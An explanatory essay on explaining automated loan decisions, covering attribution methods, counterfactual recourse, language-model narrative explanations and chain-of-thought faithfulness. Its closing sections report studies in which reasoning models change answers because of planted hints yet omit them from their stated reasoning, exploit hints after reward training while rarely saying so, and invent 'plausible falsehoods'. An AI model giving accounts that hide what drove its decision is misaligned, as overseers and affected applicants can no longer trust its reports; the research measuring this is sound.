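SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, applies the Shapley value to machine-learning models. It takes the model, the case to explain and a background sample of other cases. A credit model can't run with its income field empty, so SHAP "removes" income by filling in values from the background sample. Exact calculation requires a score for every combination of kept and removed inputs, which means 8 combinations for three inputs but over a million for twenty. Kernel SHAP, a common version, scores only some of the combinations, then fits a weighted linear regression whose coefficients estimate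 the Shapley values. SHAP gives each input a share, and the shares add up to the difference between this case's score and the average score in the background sample.

LIME, published by Marco Ribeiro and colleagues in 2016, makes many slightly altered copies of a case and scores them with the model. It then fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to those scores, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The output is the coefficients of this simple model, called a local surrogate model. If all the altered copies of our applicant have a debt ratio above 25 and at least one missed payment, the new rule applies to every copy. LIME then recovers the original weights of 2, −3 and −40, and the rule's effect becomes part of the constant term.

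Integrated gradients, from 2017, needs a model whose output changes smoothly enough to have slopes, such as a neural network. It also needs a case and a baseline to compare it with. The method moves from the baseline to the case in a straight line, in small steps, and at each step measures how steeply the output responds to each input. Each share is then:

Share of input j = (value in the case − value in the baseline) × average slope for j along the line

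These shares also add up to the gap. The lender's rule produces a sudden drop, which has no slope, so suppose we replace the drop with a very steep slope and let the number of missed payments take fractional values. On the line from the comparison applicant to the refused applicant, missed payments have already risen above zero when the debt ratio passes 25 at the halfway point. The debt ratio therefore triggers the rule and is assigned all 30 points.

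| Method | Income | Debt ratio | Missed payments | Meaning of the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | −20 | −45 | −95 | Points of the 160-point gap |
| Integrated gradients | −20 | −60 | −80 | Points of the 160-point gap |
| LIME | +2 | −3 | −40 | Points per unit of the input |

All three rows are correct results of their procedures. The first two divide the same gap between the same two applicants, but the amounts they attribute to the debt ratio differ by 15 points.

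### The choice of comparison case

The shares also depend on which applicant the lender picks for comparison. Suppose it uses a second approved applicant, who has an income of 50, a debt ratio of 40 and no missed payments, and scores exactly 480. The refused applicant is 100 points behind, and the Shapley values are −20 for income, +30 for the debt ratio and −110 for the missed payments. The refused applicant's debt ratio of 30 counted against them in the first comparison, where the approved applicant's ratio was 20, but it counts in their favour here because the second applicant's is 40.

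SHAP averages over a background sample instead of relying on one comparison. If the sample consisted of just these two approved applicants, the debt ratio's share would be −7.5, which describes neither comparison well. The lender must also choose whether the sample includes, for example, all past applicants or only those it approved, and this determines which group the refused applicant is compared with.

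Background samples go out of date as well. Shivogo (2025), in *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift*, studied this with lending data from 2015 to 2024 and warns that a borrower could get a different explanation for the same outcome six months later. He reports that regularly replacing the background sample with recent borrowers made explanations more stable over time. But explanations should sometimes change. If everyone else's debts have risen, an applicant's debt ratio has become better in comparison, and the share attributed to it should change.

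### Correlated inputs

SHAP's usual way of removing an input treats the inputs as if they could change separately, but often they can't. The refused applicant earns 40 thousand and spends 12 thousand on debt, so the debt ratio is 30%. Raising income to 50 thousand while leaving the ratio at 30% implies debt payments of 15 thousand. If the applicant got a raise to 50 thousand and still spent 12 thousand on debt, the ratio would fall to 24% and the new rule would no longer apply. The score would then rise by 68 points, although income's share of the gap is only 20 points.

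Another version of SHAP fills in values from people who resemble the applicant in other ways, so the combinations are more realistic. However, it can attribute a large share of the result to an input that the model ignores. For example, if people in one postcode miss more payments, it can attribute part of a poor result to the postcode even though the loan formula doesn't include it.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that a single group of correlated inputs is enough to make attribution by individual input fail, even for very simple functions. It proposes giving each group one share. For our applicant, income and the debt ratio would get −65 together, and the missed payments −95. This avoids dividing credit between correlated inputs, but the applicant learns less about each of them.

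### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan refusal where the first method showed a bankruptcy counting towards refusal and the second showed the bankruptcy counting against refusal.

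Nearly all the interviewees thought the raw numbers from different methods weren't comparable, since LIME gives slopes and SHAP gives shares, so they compared which inputs came top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues based six measures on these comparisons. Rank agreement, for example, is the fraction of the top inputs that hold the same position in both explanations, and sign agreement is the fraction that appear in both with the same sign. The Shapley values from our two comparison applicants put the inputs in the same order, so their rank agreement is 1, but the debt ratio's sign differs, so their sign agreement is two-thirds.

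Krishna and colleagues then applied six methods to several models and four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement was stronger on a German credit dataset with 20 inputs than on the COMPAS data with seven, and it was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression. It was stronger still for news articles, where most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top words in the same position. For images, LIME and Kernel SHAP largely agreed about which patches mattered, but the pixel rankings from two methods based on slopes were almost uncorrelated.

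The researchers also showed about two dozen people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. When Kernel SHAP was one of the options, they chose it about two-thirds of the time.

Some disagreement between explanation methods is harmless, because they answer different questions. But it also lets a lender choose the explanation that is easiest to defend, and deliberate manipulation of the model can make this worse. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This would spare data scientists some confusion, but two methods that agree can still both be misleading.

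### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and integrated gradients can fail to predict what would happen if an input changed slightly, though people often use them for this.

For example, suppose two models score applicants on income alone, and an applicant earning 40,000 is compared with one earning 50,000. In the first model, the score rises by 2 points for every extra thousand, so the lower earner is 20 points behind. In the second, the score falls by 2 points per thousand between 38,000 and 42,000, then rises by 3 points per thousand up to 50,000, so the lower earner is again 20 points behind (−4 + 24 = 20). Both methods give income a share of −20 in both models, but a raise from 40,000 to 42,000 would increase the lower earner's score in the first model and reduce it in the second.

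The theorem generalises this example. It has three conditions:

1. The attribution method is "complete", so that the shares add up to the gap, and "linear", so that if a model just adds up separate effects, each input gets the share it would get by itself. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both requirements.
2. The input can vary continuously around the case, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
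3. The model could be any member of a flexible family. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough.

Someone might use the shares to judge whether a model's output rises or falls with an input. They would have one success rate for models where it rises and another for models where it falls. Under these conditions, the two worst-case rates can't add up to more than 100%, which tossing a coin also achieves. The proof shows that for any behaviour near the case and any share, some model in the family has both. This is possible because the share depends on the model's behaviour near the baseline, far from the case, which can vary freely without affecting its behaviour near the case.

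The third condition excludes the simplest models. SHAP and integrated gradients correctly describe a linear model, such as the original loan formula. But Bilodeau and colleagues also studied a family of simple curves with one input, and found that the share had the wrong sign for more than a quarter of them on average.

The theorem's worst case might be rare in practice, so the researchers tested neural networks trained on five tables of data and three sets of images. They used each attribution method to judge whether raising an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain slopes, which the theorem doesn't cover, sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images.

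The theorem limits what someone can conclude from the shares alone. A lender that builds its model so that the score always rises with income knows without the shares that a raise will increase it. If the second model in the example were a GAM, the loan officer could see the dip between 38 and 42 in the income curve, which the single number −20 doesn't show.

### Matching the method to the question

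A defender of attribution methods can accept the theorem and reply that people have used the methods for the wrong question. Shapley's axioms say how to divide a gap. They don't promise that an input's share will predict the effect of changing it, and for our applicant it doesn't. Without the missed payments, the score would rise by 110 points, although their share is 95. Different questions about the same refusal need different methods:

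| Question | Method | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How does the gap with the comparison applicant divide up? | Shapley value | −20, −45 and −95 |
| What does a small change in the debt ratio do? | Slope near this case, as in LIME | 3 points per percentage point |
| What would the score be without missed payments? | Run the model again | 490, which is an approval |

Bilodeau and colleagues also advise defining the task first, then measuring the answer as directly as possible. This often means running the model many times with altered inputs. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a model responds to small changes in ten inputs. The check never raises a false alarm and detects more than 90% of real effects, provided that the model's output can't change too abruptly. This takes more computing than a single attribution, but it is usually practical for a lender checking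 a model that decides on loans.

The reply has limits because an applicant who sees "−95 for missed payments" will probably think they would gain 95 points by not missing any, whatever question the lender meant to answer. To prevent this, the lender would have to state the comparison and explain that the shares are not predictions.

Some recent evidence favours attribution methods. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* tests explanations by using them to build a new predictor and checking how much accuracy is lost. The loss was small on the datasets it covers, so the paper concludes that an accurate black box with explanations shows nearly as much as an interpretable model would have. This is a serious answer to Rudin, but the test measures performance over many cases, and an applicant needs the explanation of one case to be right. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues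 (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, tested the faithfulness of individual explanations on 32 datasets and found that the quality of an explanation doesn't always correspond to the accuracy of the model.

A programming error can make even a suitable method give a wrong answer. The predictor study found, while its test was being developed, that the obvious way to read LIME's output reversed the sign of every coefficient. A lender that made this mistake would tell applicants that missing payments had raised their scores. The researchers now check their code by running LIME on a model whose output they know rises with a certain input and confirming that the coefficient is positive.

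## Counterfactual explanations and recourse

An applicant who knows how much each input contributed to a refusal still may not know what would have got them the loan. A counterfactual explanation tells them, by stating a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. Under the lender's original formula, without the extra rule about debt ratios, the refused applicant scores 410 and needs 70 more points to reach the cutoff of 480. Any of these would have been enough:

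- an income of 75 thousand instead of 40 (+70 points, for a score of 480)
- no missed payments instead of two (+80 points, for a score of 490)
- one missed payment and a debt ratio of 20 instead of 30 (+40 and +30 points, for a score of 480)

All of these are faithful to the formula, so the lender needs some way to choose between them.

### Finding the nearest approval

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining a decision by finding the smallest change to the input that would produce the desired result. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, and argued that people can do all three without understanding how the model works internally.

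Training adjusts a model's weights to fit the data. Wachter and colleagues do the reverse, keeping the weights fixed and adjusting one person's inputs. They search for the altered inputs x′ that minimise this sum:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's actual inputs, x′ is the altered inputs, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered inputs, and y′ is the target score. The decision term, (f(x′) − y′)², measures how far the new score is from the target. The distance term, d(x, x′), measures how much the inputs have changed. The number λ sets how much missing the target matters compared with changing the inputs. The procedure raises λ and repeats the search until the score is close enough to the target.

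For example, suppose only income can change and each extra 10 thousand adds 1 to the distance. With λ at 0.01, the search stops at an income of 73.75 thousand, where the score is 2.5 points below the cutoff. With λ at 1, it stops only 0.025 points below.

The squared term also penalises overshooting, such as a score of 490, which makes little sense for a loan because the applicant only needs to reach the cutoff. Other researchers often replace the term with a requirement that x′ gets the other decision, and the comparison below does the same.

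### How the distance decides the answer

Adding up the raw changes would treat an extra thousand in income as equal to one missed payment. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much people usually vary on that input:

d(x, x′) = sum over inputs of |change in input| ÷ MAD of input

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance between people's values and the middle value. Adding up absolute changes tends to produce counterfactuals that alter only a few inputs, which makes them easier to explain.

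Suppose the lender's applicants have a MAD of 12.5 for the debt ratio and 1 for missed payments. The table shows the distance to each answer, with the smallest in bold.

| Distance used | Income of 75 | No missed payments | One missed payment, debt ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw changes | 35 | **2** | 11 |
| Divided by MAD, income MAD of 10 | 3.5 | 2 | **1.8** |
| Divided by MAD, income MAD of 25 | **1.4** | 2 | 1.8 |

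Each distance measure selects a different answer. The last two rows use the same applicant and formula and differ only in how widely other applicants' incomes vary, which is an odd reason to give someone different advice.

Wachter and colleagues found a similar effect in a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, entrance exam score and earlier grades. They looked for changes that would have given one Black student an average prediction. Using plain squared distances, they had to change the student's race to white, the exam score from 28 to 28.9, and the grade-point average from 3.3 to 5.3, which is outside the normal range. Using the MAD distance, they had to change the race to white and the exam score to 33.5, but not the grade-point average.

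Nobody can act on a counterfactual that changes their race, but it is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the ways the decision depended on the inputs.

### Changes a person can make

The applicant can't go back and make the two missed payments. For this reason, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, look for recourse, a realistic action by which a person can get a better decision. They state the problem as:

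Minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approval and a ∈ A(x)

The action a is a list of changes, and A(x) is the set of actions that are feasible for this person. A(x) can specify that age can't fall, that someone can gain a doctorate but not lose one, and that the number of credit cards must be a whole number. For a linear model, standard software took under a tenth of a second to either find the easiest feasible action or prove that none would work. The proof is useful because an ordinary search for counterfactuals can miss an action that exists.

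Ustun and colleagues used the method to audit models trained on 30,000 credit card customers. The models varied in how strongly training pushed their weights towards zero. This hardly affected their accuracy, but the strictest settings left some people with no recourse. Among those who had recourse, the smallest change the median person had to make on some input rose from at least 20 percentiles to at least 39. They traced the lack of recourse to an input recording whether someone had *ever* defaulted, and suggest recording only recent defaults. Similarly, if our lender counted missed payments for only two years, the applicant could get the loan by waiting.

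Training data also affect the cost of recourse. In one experiment, the median cost for young adults was 0.66 under a model trained without anyone under 35, compared with 0.14 under a model trained on everyone. Both models approved the same share of people.

If the missed payments stay on the applicant's record, the applicant can still get approved in several ways, such as with an income of 75, a debt ratio of 6, or an income of 60 and a debt ratio of 20. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, since the nearest one may depend on something they can't change. Ustun and colleagues produce a list of options, called a flipset, by finding the easiest action, ruling out actions that change the same combination of inputs, and searching again. This seems better than giving only the nearest counterfactual, because the applicant knows whether a raise is more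 realistic than paying off debt and the lender usually doesn't.

### The effects of an action

An action can be feasible even if it assumes an implausible combination of inputs. For example, if an applicant's income rises to 75 thousand and their debt ratio is 30%, their annual debt payments must have grown from 12 thousand to 22.5 thousand. This is implausible because a raise would more likely lower the ratio.

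Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that advice should take such effects into account. They represent an action as an intervention in a causal model, a set of equations showing how each input affects the others, and predict the result in three steps. For our applicant, these are:

1. Use the current figures to work out what will stay the same, which here is the 12 thousand a year spent on debt.
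2. Apply the action by setting income to 60.
3. Recalculate whatever depends on income. The debt ratio becomes 12 ÷ 60, or 20%.

The new score is 500 + 120 − 60 − 80 = 480, so the application is approved. The applicant therefore needs a raise of 20 thousand, not the 35 thousand in the original counterfactual.

Karimi and colleagues tested this on 50 people whom models had classed as risky in a German credit dataset. Actions taken directly from counterfactuals required on average 39% more effort than those from their own method for a logistic regression, and 65% more for a decision tree. In one case, a 32-year-old man following the counterfactual would have had to wait six years. Under their method, he would have had to wait one year and borrow 800 dollars less, which would also have shortened the repayment period.

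These reductions in effort depend on how the researchers chose to measure effort and on causal equations they estimated from the data. Nobody actually followed the advice. Wachter and colleagues had deliberately left out causal models because accurate ones are hard to build and people can check their records for mistakes without them. That is a good defence of using counterfactuals to contest a decision, but advice about the future has to assume something about what an action will change, and assuming that it changes nothing else will often be wrong.

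Side effects can also work against the applicant. Suppose the applicant takes a job paying 60 thousand and buys a car to get there, with loan payments of 3 thousand a year. The debt ratio is then 25, the score is 465 and the lender refuses again. Ustun and colleagues note that this can happen when a flipset doesn't list every input, and suggest telling people which unlisted inputs must stay the same.

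### Satisfying the model without lowering the risk

Recourse can help a person get past the model without making them more likely to repay. Some of the flipsets that Ustun and colleagues produced from the German data included getting a telephone. Another, for a 28-year-old, included having one payment 60 to 89 days late instead of none. These changes would improve the person's score because of patterns in the data, but getting a telephone doesn't make someone able to repay a loan, and paying late is bad advice.

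Ustun and colleagues suggest that a lender could check whether applicants benefit from gaming its model by comparing the easiest action that changes only causes of creditworthiness, such as income, with the easiest one that may also change something applicants can manipulate, such as a social media profile. If the second is much easier, applicants do benefit from gaming the model, and the lender may change it.

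Applicants can also lose out when a lender retrains its model on people who followed its advice. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) studies this problem. Suppose a model adds a score for a cause of repayment to a score for an effect of being reliable, and approves anyone whose total is at least zero. A person with −2 for the cause can get approved by raising the effect to 2. If many people do this, the effect stops predicting repayment, and the retrained model relies mostly on the cause. It then rejects the people who followed the lender's advice. The paper concludes that, without further assumptions, only recourse aimed at improving the real outcome, in this case repayment, is guaranteed to remain valid after this kind of retraining.

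### When the lender retrains the model

A model can change for reasons unrelated to recourse. Suppose our applicant spends a year reaching an income of 60 thousand and a debt ratio of 20, but meanwhile the lender retrains its formula and the weight on income falls from 2 to 1.9. The score is now 474, so the lender refuses again. Advice to make the smallest sufficient change is especially vulnerable because it takes people only just past the cutoff.

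*Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020) found that advice from leading methods could become invalid when a lender updated its model with newer data, data from another place or corrected records. It also proved a trade-off between the effort recourse requires and the chance that it becomes invalid. In response, *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) introduced ROAR, which searches for advice that would still work after a range of possible model changes. *ElliCE* (2026) searches for advice that holds across many models that fit the data almost equally well.

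Robust recourse is the smallest change that would lead to approval under at least a share p of the possible future models. If our applicant aimed for an income of 65 thousand and still paid 12 thousand on debt, the score under the retrained formula would be about 488. The applicant would need to earn the extra 5 thousand to be protected against the retraining.

In *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) tested who bears that burden. They split each of 39 datasets in half, trained a model on one half and gave recourse advice to the people it refused. They then assumed that everyone followed the advice, trained new models on the other half and counted how much of the advice still worked. They repeated this 7,020 times with different data splits, models and settings, using ROAR, ElliCE and one other method.

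On most datasets, the settings that made advice last longer also widened the gap between demographic groups in the burden of recourse. This burden combines how often a group is refused with how much its members must change. The researchers explain that the safest advice sends people towards the parts of the data where approvals most outnumber refusals, and that those parts usually reflect the majority's behaviour. Some methods kept recommending larger changes after the share of valid advice had stopped rising.

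Ganesh and colleagues object to making applicants carry the whole burden. A lender can usually train several models that are about equally good, and they propose that it choose one that honours its earlier advice. If each model has a probability p of approving someone who followed the advice, the chance that at least one of k independently chosen models does so is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With three models, a 50% probability rises to 87.5%, but a 5% probability rises only to about 14%. People near the cutoff benefit most, which the researchers consider fair because a random choice of model affects them most.

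However, the formula covers one person, and the lender has to use one model for everybody. A model that lets the lender keep its promise to our applicant may force it to break its promise to somebody else. In the experiments, choosing the best of 10 models still increased the share of valid advice, and choosing from 100 increased it further, but some advice failed even then. A lender could avoid the problem by promising to honour its advice for a fixed period, even if it changed models. It would have to approve some loans that its new model rated too risky, but the lender seems better placed to bear that risk than an applicant who has spent a year following its instructions.

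### Which explanations people prefer

Researchers often assume that people like counterfactual explanations. Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, tested this with 216 American participants in one study and 960 in another. Participants read about someone who had seen a targeted advert or applied for a loan, and chose which of two explanations that person would prefer. One was a counterfactual and the other ranked the inputs that had mattered most.

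Participants preferred a list of the inputs that had counted towards the decision, both for adverts and after a loan approval. After a loan refusal, counterfactuals were less unpopular, and participants showed no significant preference between the formats. On a scale where the formats average zero, counterfactuals scored −0.92 for small loans and −1.00 for mortgages after an approval, compared with −0.15 and 0.02 after a refusal.

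Ramon and colleagues had predicted a difference because people tend to favour positive information. A counterfactual describes how a refused applicant could have succeeded, or how an approved applicant could have been refused. Another reason, suggested by Miller's work, is that people usually compare an outcome with the one they expected, and an approved applicant may not have expected a refusal.

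Participants also generally preferred explanations with six inputs to those with three, although the difference was not significant for refusals of small loans. For loan decisions, they preferred specific inputs to broad categories.

The participants were choosing on behalf of an imaginary person, and someone who has been refused money they need may care more about what to do next. The study measured only which explanations people liked, so it can't show whether counterfactuals help applicants get a loan or help loan officers make more accurate decisions.

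## Explanations that language models give in words

Attributions and counterfactuals are numbers, and most applicants can't use them until someone turns them into sentences. A language model can write those sentences about another model's decision. A language model that a lender uses to decide on loans can also write reasons for its own decisions, either before or after it gives them. These explanations all read much the same, but how faithful they can be depends on what the language model computes them from.

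A language model writes in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. It computes every token from all the text so far, which includes the user's instructions (the prompt) and whatever the model has already written. Suppose our applicant's refusal comes with a paragraph about missed payments. The paragraph could be any of these:

| Kind of text | Computed from | What it could faithfully report |
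|---|---|---|
| Narrated attribution | Another model's attributions, with instructions for writing about them | The attributions |
| Explanation after the answer | The application and the refusal already written | What caused the refusal, though nothing in the procedure ensures this |
| Chain of thought | The application, before any answer exists | The steps that lead to the refusal, if the model relies on them |

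### Turning attributions into prose

*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that uses the language model GPT-4o to put SHAP attributions into words. The prompt contains a sentence on what the original model predicts and a list of the most important inputs, each with its value and share. For example, GPT-4o turns a living area of 2,090 square feet with a share of 16,382.07 into a sentence saying that the living space adds about $16,400 to a house's predicted price. For our applicant, one item in the list might be "missed payments, 2, −95".

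GPT-4o has no access to how the original model works, so its text can only be as faithful as the SHAP values. Zytek says in MIT News' *Enabling AI to explain its predictions in plain language* that using the language model only for the wording limits its chances of introducing errors.

Language models introduce some errors into explanations, especially when users ask for a particular style. With no examples to imitate, GPT-4o scored 4 out of 4 for accuracy but only 0.85 for conciseness. With one handwritten example, conciseness rose to about 3.7 and accuracy fell to 3.3. Adding three machine-written examples that had passed a check raised accuracy to 3.8.

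These scores also come from GPT-4o, which receives the SHAP values and the finished text in a second prompt and grades the text. Its accuracy grades matched human labels on 96% of 50 test cases, but on one dataset about malware, the texts scored zero for accuracy. Zytek and colleagues think this may be because the texts used phrases like "the larger file size", and the grader had no figures for other files to compare with. The grader therefore probably marked some accurate texts as wrong.

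In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 for a "plausible, fluent story" about why a model could have made its prediction. In one of their sample stories, a refused loan applicant lives in "their own house", although the table in the prompt lists the applicant as renting.

Their survey on misclassified images found that the underlying explanation added little to how convincing an account was. Participants wrote their own account of each mistake and compared it with GPT-4's. When GPT-4 had been given a counterfactual, such as "without the cloud, the model would not have called this lighthouse a missile", 75.4% found its account at least as convincing as their own. When GPT-4 had no counterfactual and was in effect guessing, the figure was 66.8%.

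### Plausible falsehoods

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, measured how often such text misstates the attributions. They had five language models write about the three most important inputs in each of 400 unfavourable predictions about credit, employment and education. The share of inputs correctly described as having helped or hurt the person ranged from 71.2% for GPT-4o mini to 98.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

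In 86% of these errors, the text presented an input that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision. The researchers call such statements plausible falsehoods. For instance, GPT-4o mini never correctly described the effect of having no checking account in the German credit data, which counterintuitively counted in applicants' favour.

A language model could easily give our applicant an explanation that contradicts the lender's own table. When the lender compared them with an approved applicant whose debt ratio was 40, our applicant's ratio of 30 received a share of +30, in their favour. A model trained on a lot of text about the dangers of debt might still write that the ratio counted against them.

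When no important input supports the decision, some models invent a reason. In a third of the student cases, all three inputs pointed towards passing. In those cases, two models from the French company Mistral presented favourable facts as risks, and told students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past".

These errors can affect some groups more than others even if the language model ignores group membership. In data on Saudi employees, one to five years of work experience was favourable, but GPT-4o mini described it as unfavourable in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had this amount of experience. As a result, the text correctly described the most important input as favourable or unfavourable for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. Hiding gender from the language model doesn't prevent this, because the error depends on experience.

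More faithful models avoided these disparities but had others. When Van den Bulck and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the race of rejected law school applicants, 38% of its explanations for non-white applicants and 12% of those for white applicants included a disclaimer that race and gender had played no part. Relabelling the non-white applicants as white reduced their rate to 10%. The disclaimers took up some of the 250-word limit, so applicants who received them learned less about the rest of their application.

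Automatic checking removes many factual errors. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, started with 100 texts, of which 31 misstated an input's value, direction or rank. A language model extracted these details from each text, ordinary code compared them with the SHAP table, and the language model then rewrote the text to fix any errors found. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, three texts still contained errors. Adding a step that asked for smoother prose made the ranking of inputs less accurate on four of the five datasets.

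This check assumes that the SHAP table is faithful to the original model. For our applicant, the debt ratio's contribution was −45 points by Shapley value and −60 by integrated gradients. A text based on either would pass if it matched its own table.

### Reasons given after the answer

If a language model makes the decision, there is no table to check its reasons against. The lender can ask "Why did you refuse this applicant?", and the model will generate a reply from the application, the refusal and the question. The reply still uses the model's internal results from reading the application, so it could in principle report what decided the case. But the model has also learned from many human explanations of loan refusals, and it could write a sensible paragraph about missed payments from those alone.

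Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) show in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* that the wording of an explanation can easily vary while the decision stays the same. They had GPT-4o predict whether people earned above a threshold or whether students would pass a course, and explain each prediction in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The prediction was the same in all three styles for 56 of 58 people in the income data and 55 of 58 students.

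The three explanations of one prediction might all give the same reasons, some more forcefully than others, so their differences don't prove that any of them was unfaithful. But the researchers' instructions determined how forceful each explanation was, so its forcefulness didn't show how strongly the evidence supported the prediction. This matters in practice because participants followed predictions more often when they came with explanations, whether the predictions were right or wrong.

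In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) propose systems whose text answers "Why does this make sense?" instead of "How did the algorithm decide?" A nurse who has to act on a recommended change of dose may well need the medical reasoning more than a list of attributions. But in the terms used here, an answer to the first question is a justification, and a refused applicant who mistook it for an explanation could be misled. Meske and colleagues present their approach as a complement to existing methods and raise the problem of keeping such text faithful.

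### The hint test

A chain of thought has a better claim to be faithful, because it comes before the answer and the model computes the answer partly from it. But the application is also still there, and the model can compute the answer directly from that. Researchers therefore need a way to find causes that the text leaves out. The most common is to add a cause themselves, usually called a hint. With an invented language model that decides on loans, the test would work like this:

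1. Give the model each loan file and record its decision.
2. Add a note to each file saying that the branch manager would refuse the loan, and run the model again.
3. Keep the cases where the decision changed from approval to refusal.
4. Count how many of the explanations in those cases mention the manager.

If 40 decisions change and 10 of the explanations mention the manager, the disclosure rate is 25%. The other 30 explanations may cite missed payments or low income. Those facts could be true, but they were also in the file when the model approved the loan, so they don't explain why its decision changed. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so a few decisions might have changed by chance. A careful tester would repeat the first step to see how often this happens.

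Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they biased models towards certain answers, for example by attributing an answer to an authority figure or by making the correct answers in the worked examples follow a pattern. The biases changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them.

Newer reasoning models are trained to write long chains of thought before they answer. In 2025 Anthropic tested two of them with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that disclosed it, so length did not indicate that an explanation was complete. Anthropic also found that rewarding models for their answers during training led them to exploit hints more often, though the models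 mentioned doing so in under 2% of cases.

### Newer measurements

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose developers have published their weights, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026. He used 498 multiple-choice questions and always hinted at a wrong answer. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rates for individual models ran from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models were not consistently better. The kind of hint made a large difference:

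| Hint | Acknowledged when it changed the answer |
|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% |
| "A Stanford professor believes this is the answer" | 53.9% |
| An answer key hidden in the question's formatting | 69.9% |
| "The automatic grading system expects this answer" | 77.7% |
| "Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access" | 79.4% |

The two lowest rates are for hints that put social pressure on the model. These hints are the most similar to what happens in an office, where a loan file is more likely to contain a manager's opinion or an earlier decision than a stolen answer key.

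DeepSeek-R1's rate of acknowledging hints rose from 39% in the earlier study to 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that this is because his hints were more explicit, his standard for acknowledgement was broader, and the model may have been updated. The increase therefore doesn't show that models have become much more open since 2025.

The rate also depends on how it is measured. The figures above come from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the text relied on the hint to reach its answer. A second procedure, which searched for keywords first and asked other models only about the unclear cases, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For the professor hint, the first procedure gave 53.9% and the second gave 97.3%, because the keyword search accepted any text that mentioned what the professor believed, even if the text then gave other grounds for its answer.

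Most users would see less than these figures suggest, because reasoning models write their chain of thought separately from the visible answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer given by one of 12 such models. Only the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 55.4% of cases, and neither text did in 11.8%. The visible answer acknowledged it in the remaining cases, roughly a third.

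Young found a similar gap and describes it as models suppressing what they have recognised. The cause may be simpler, since the visible answer is a short reply and usually leaves out most of the working. Either way, a lender that shows applicants only the final answer would often withhold the part that mentions the manager's note.

### Whether the answer depends on the text

The hint test checks only whether a chain of thought mentions one cause that the researchers chose, so a chain of thought that passes can still be wrong about everything else. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) takes a more general approach and considers how the answer depends on the text. To be faithful, the text must be sufficient, meaning that it determines the answer, and necessary, meaning that the model doesn't reach the answer directly from the prompt. A text can look sufficient without being necessary.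 For example, if a model settles on a refusal as soon as it reads the file and then writes three paragraphs that support it, the paragraphs will appear to determine the refusal even though the model had already reached it.

Researchers test whether a language model relies on its written reasoning by altering that reasoning. If the answer stays the same, the model probably wasn't relying on it. In a 2023 study of Claude models, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, added mistakes to them and paraphrased them. They found that how much the models relied on their reasoning varied a great deal from task to task.

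*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) combines this idea with the hint test. In 100 examples, the model switched to the hinted answer in 58, had already been giving that answer in 37, and did not adopt it in 5. The hint test discards the 37 because the answer didn't change, but in those cases too, adding the hint sharply reduced the number of reasoning steps that affected the answer. It seems that a hint can replace the reasoning as the basis for an answer even when the answer stays the same.

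A model's stated reasoning barely changes when its answer does, which is another sign of weak dependence between the two. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared texts in which a model reached opposite conclusions on the same question. Those texts were 96% as similar to each other as texts that reached the same conclusion. GPT-4o was the only model tested whose reasoning clearly changed along with its answer.

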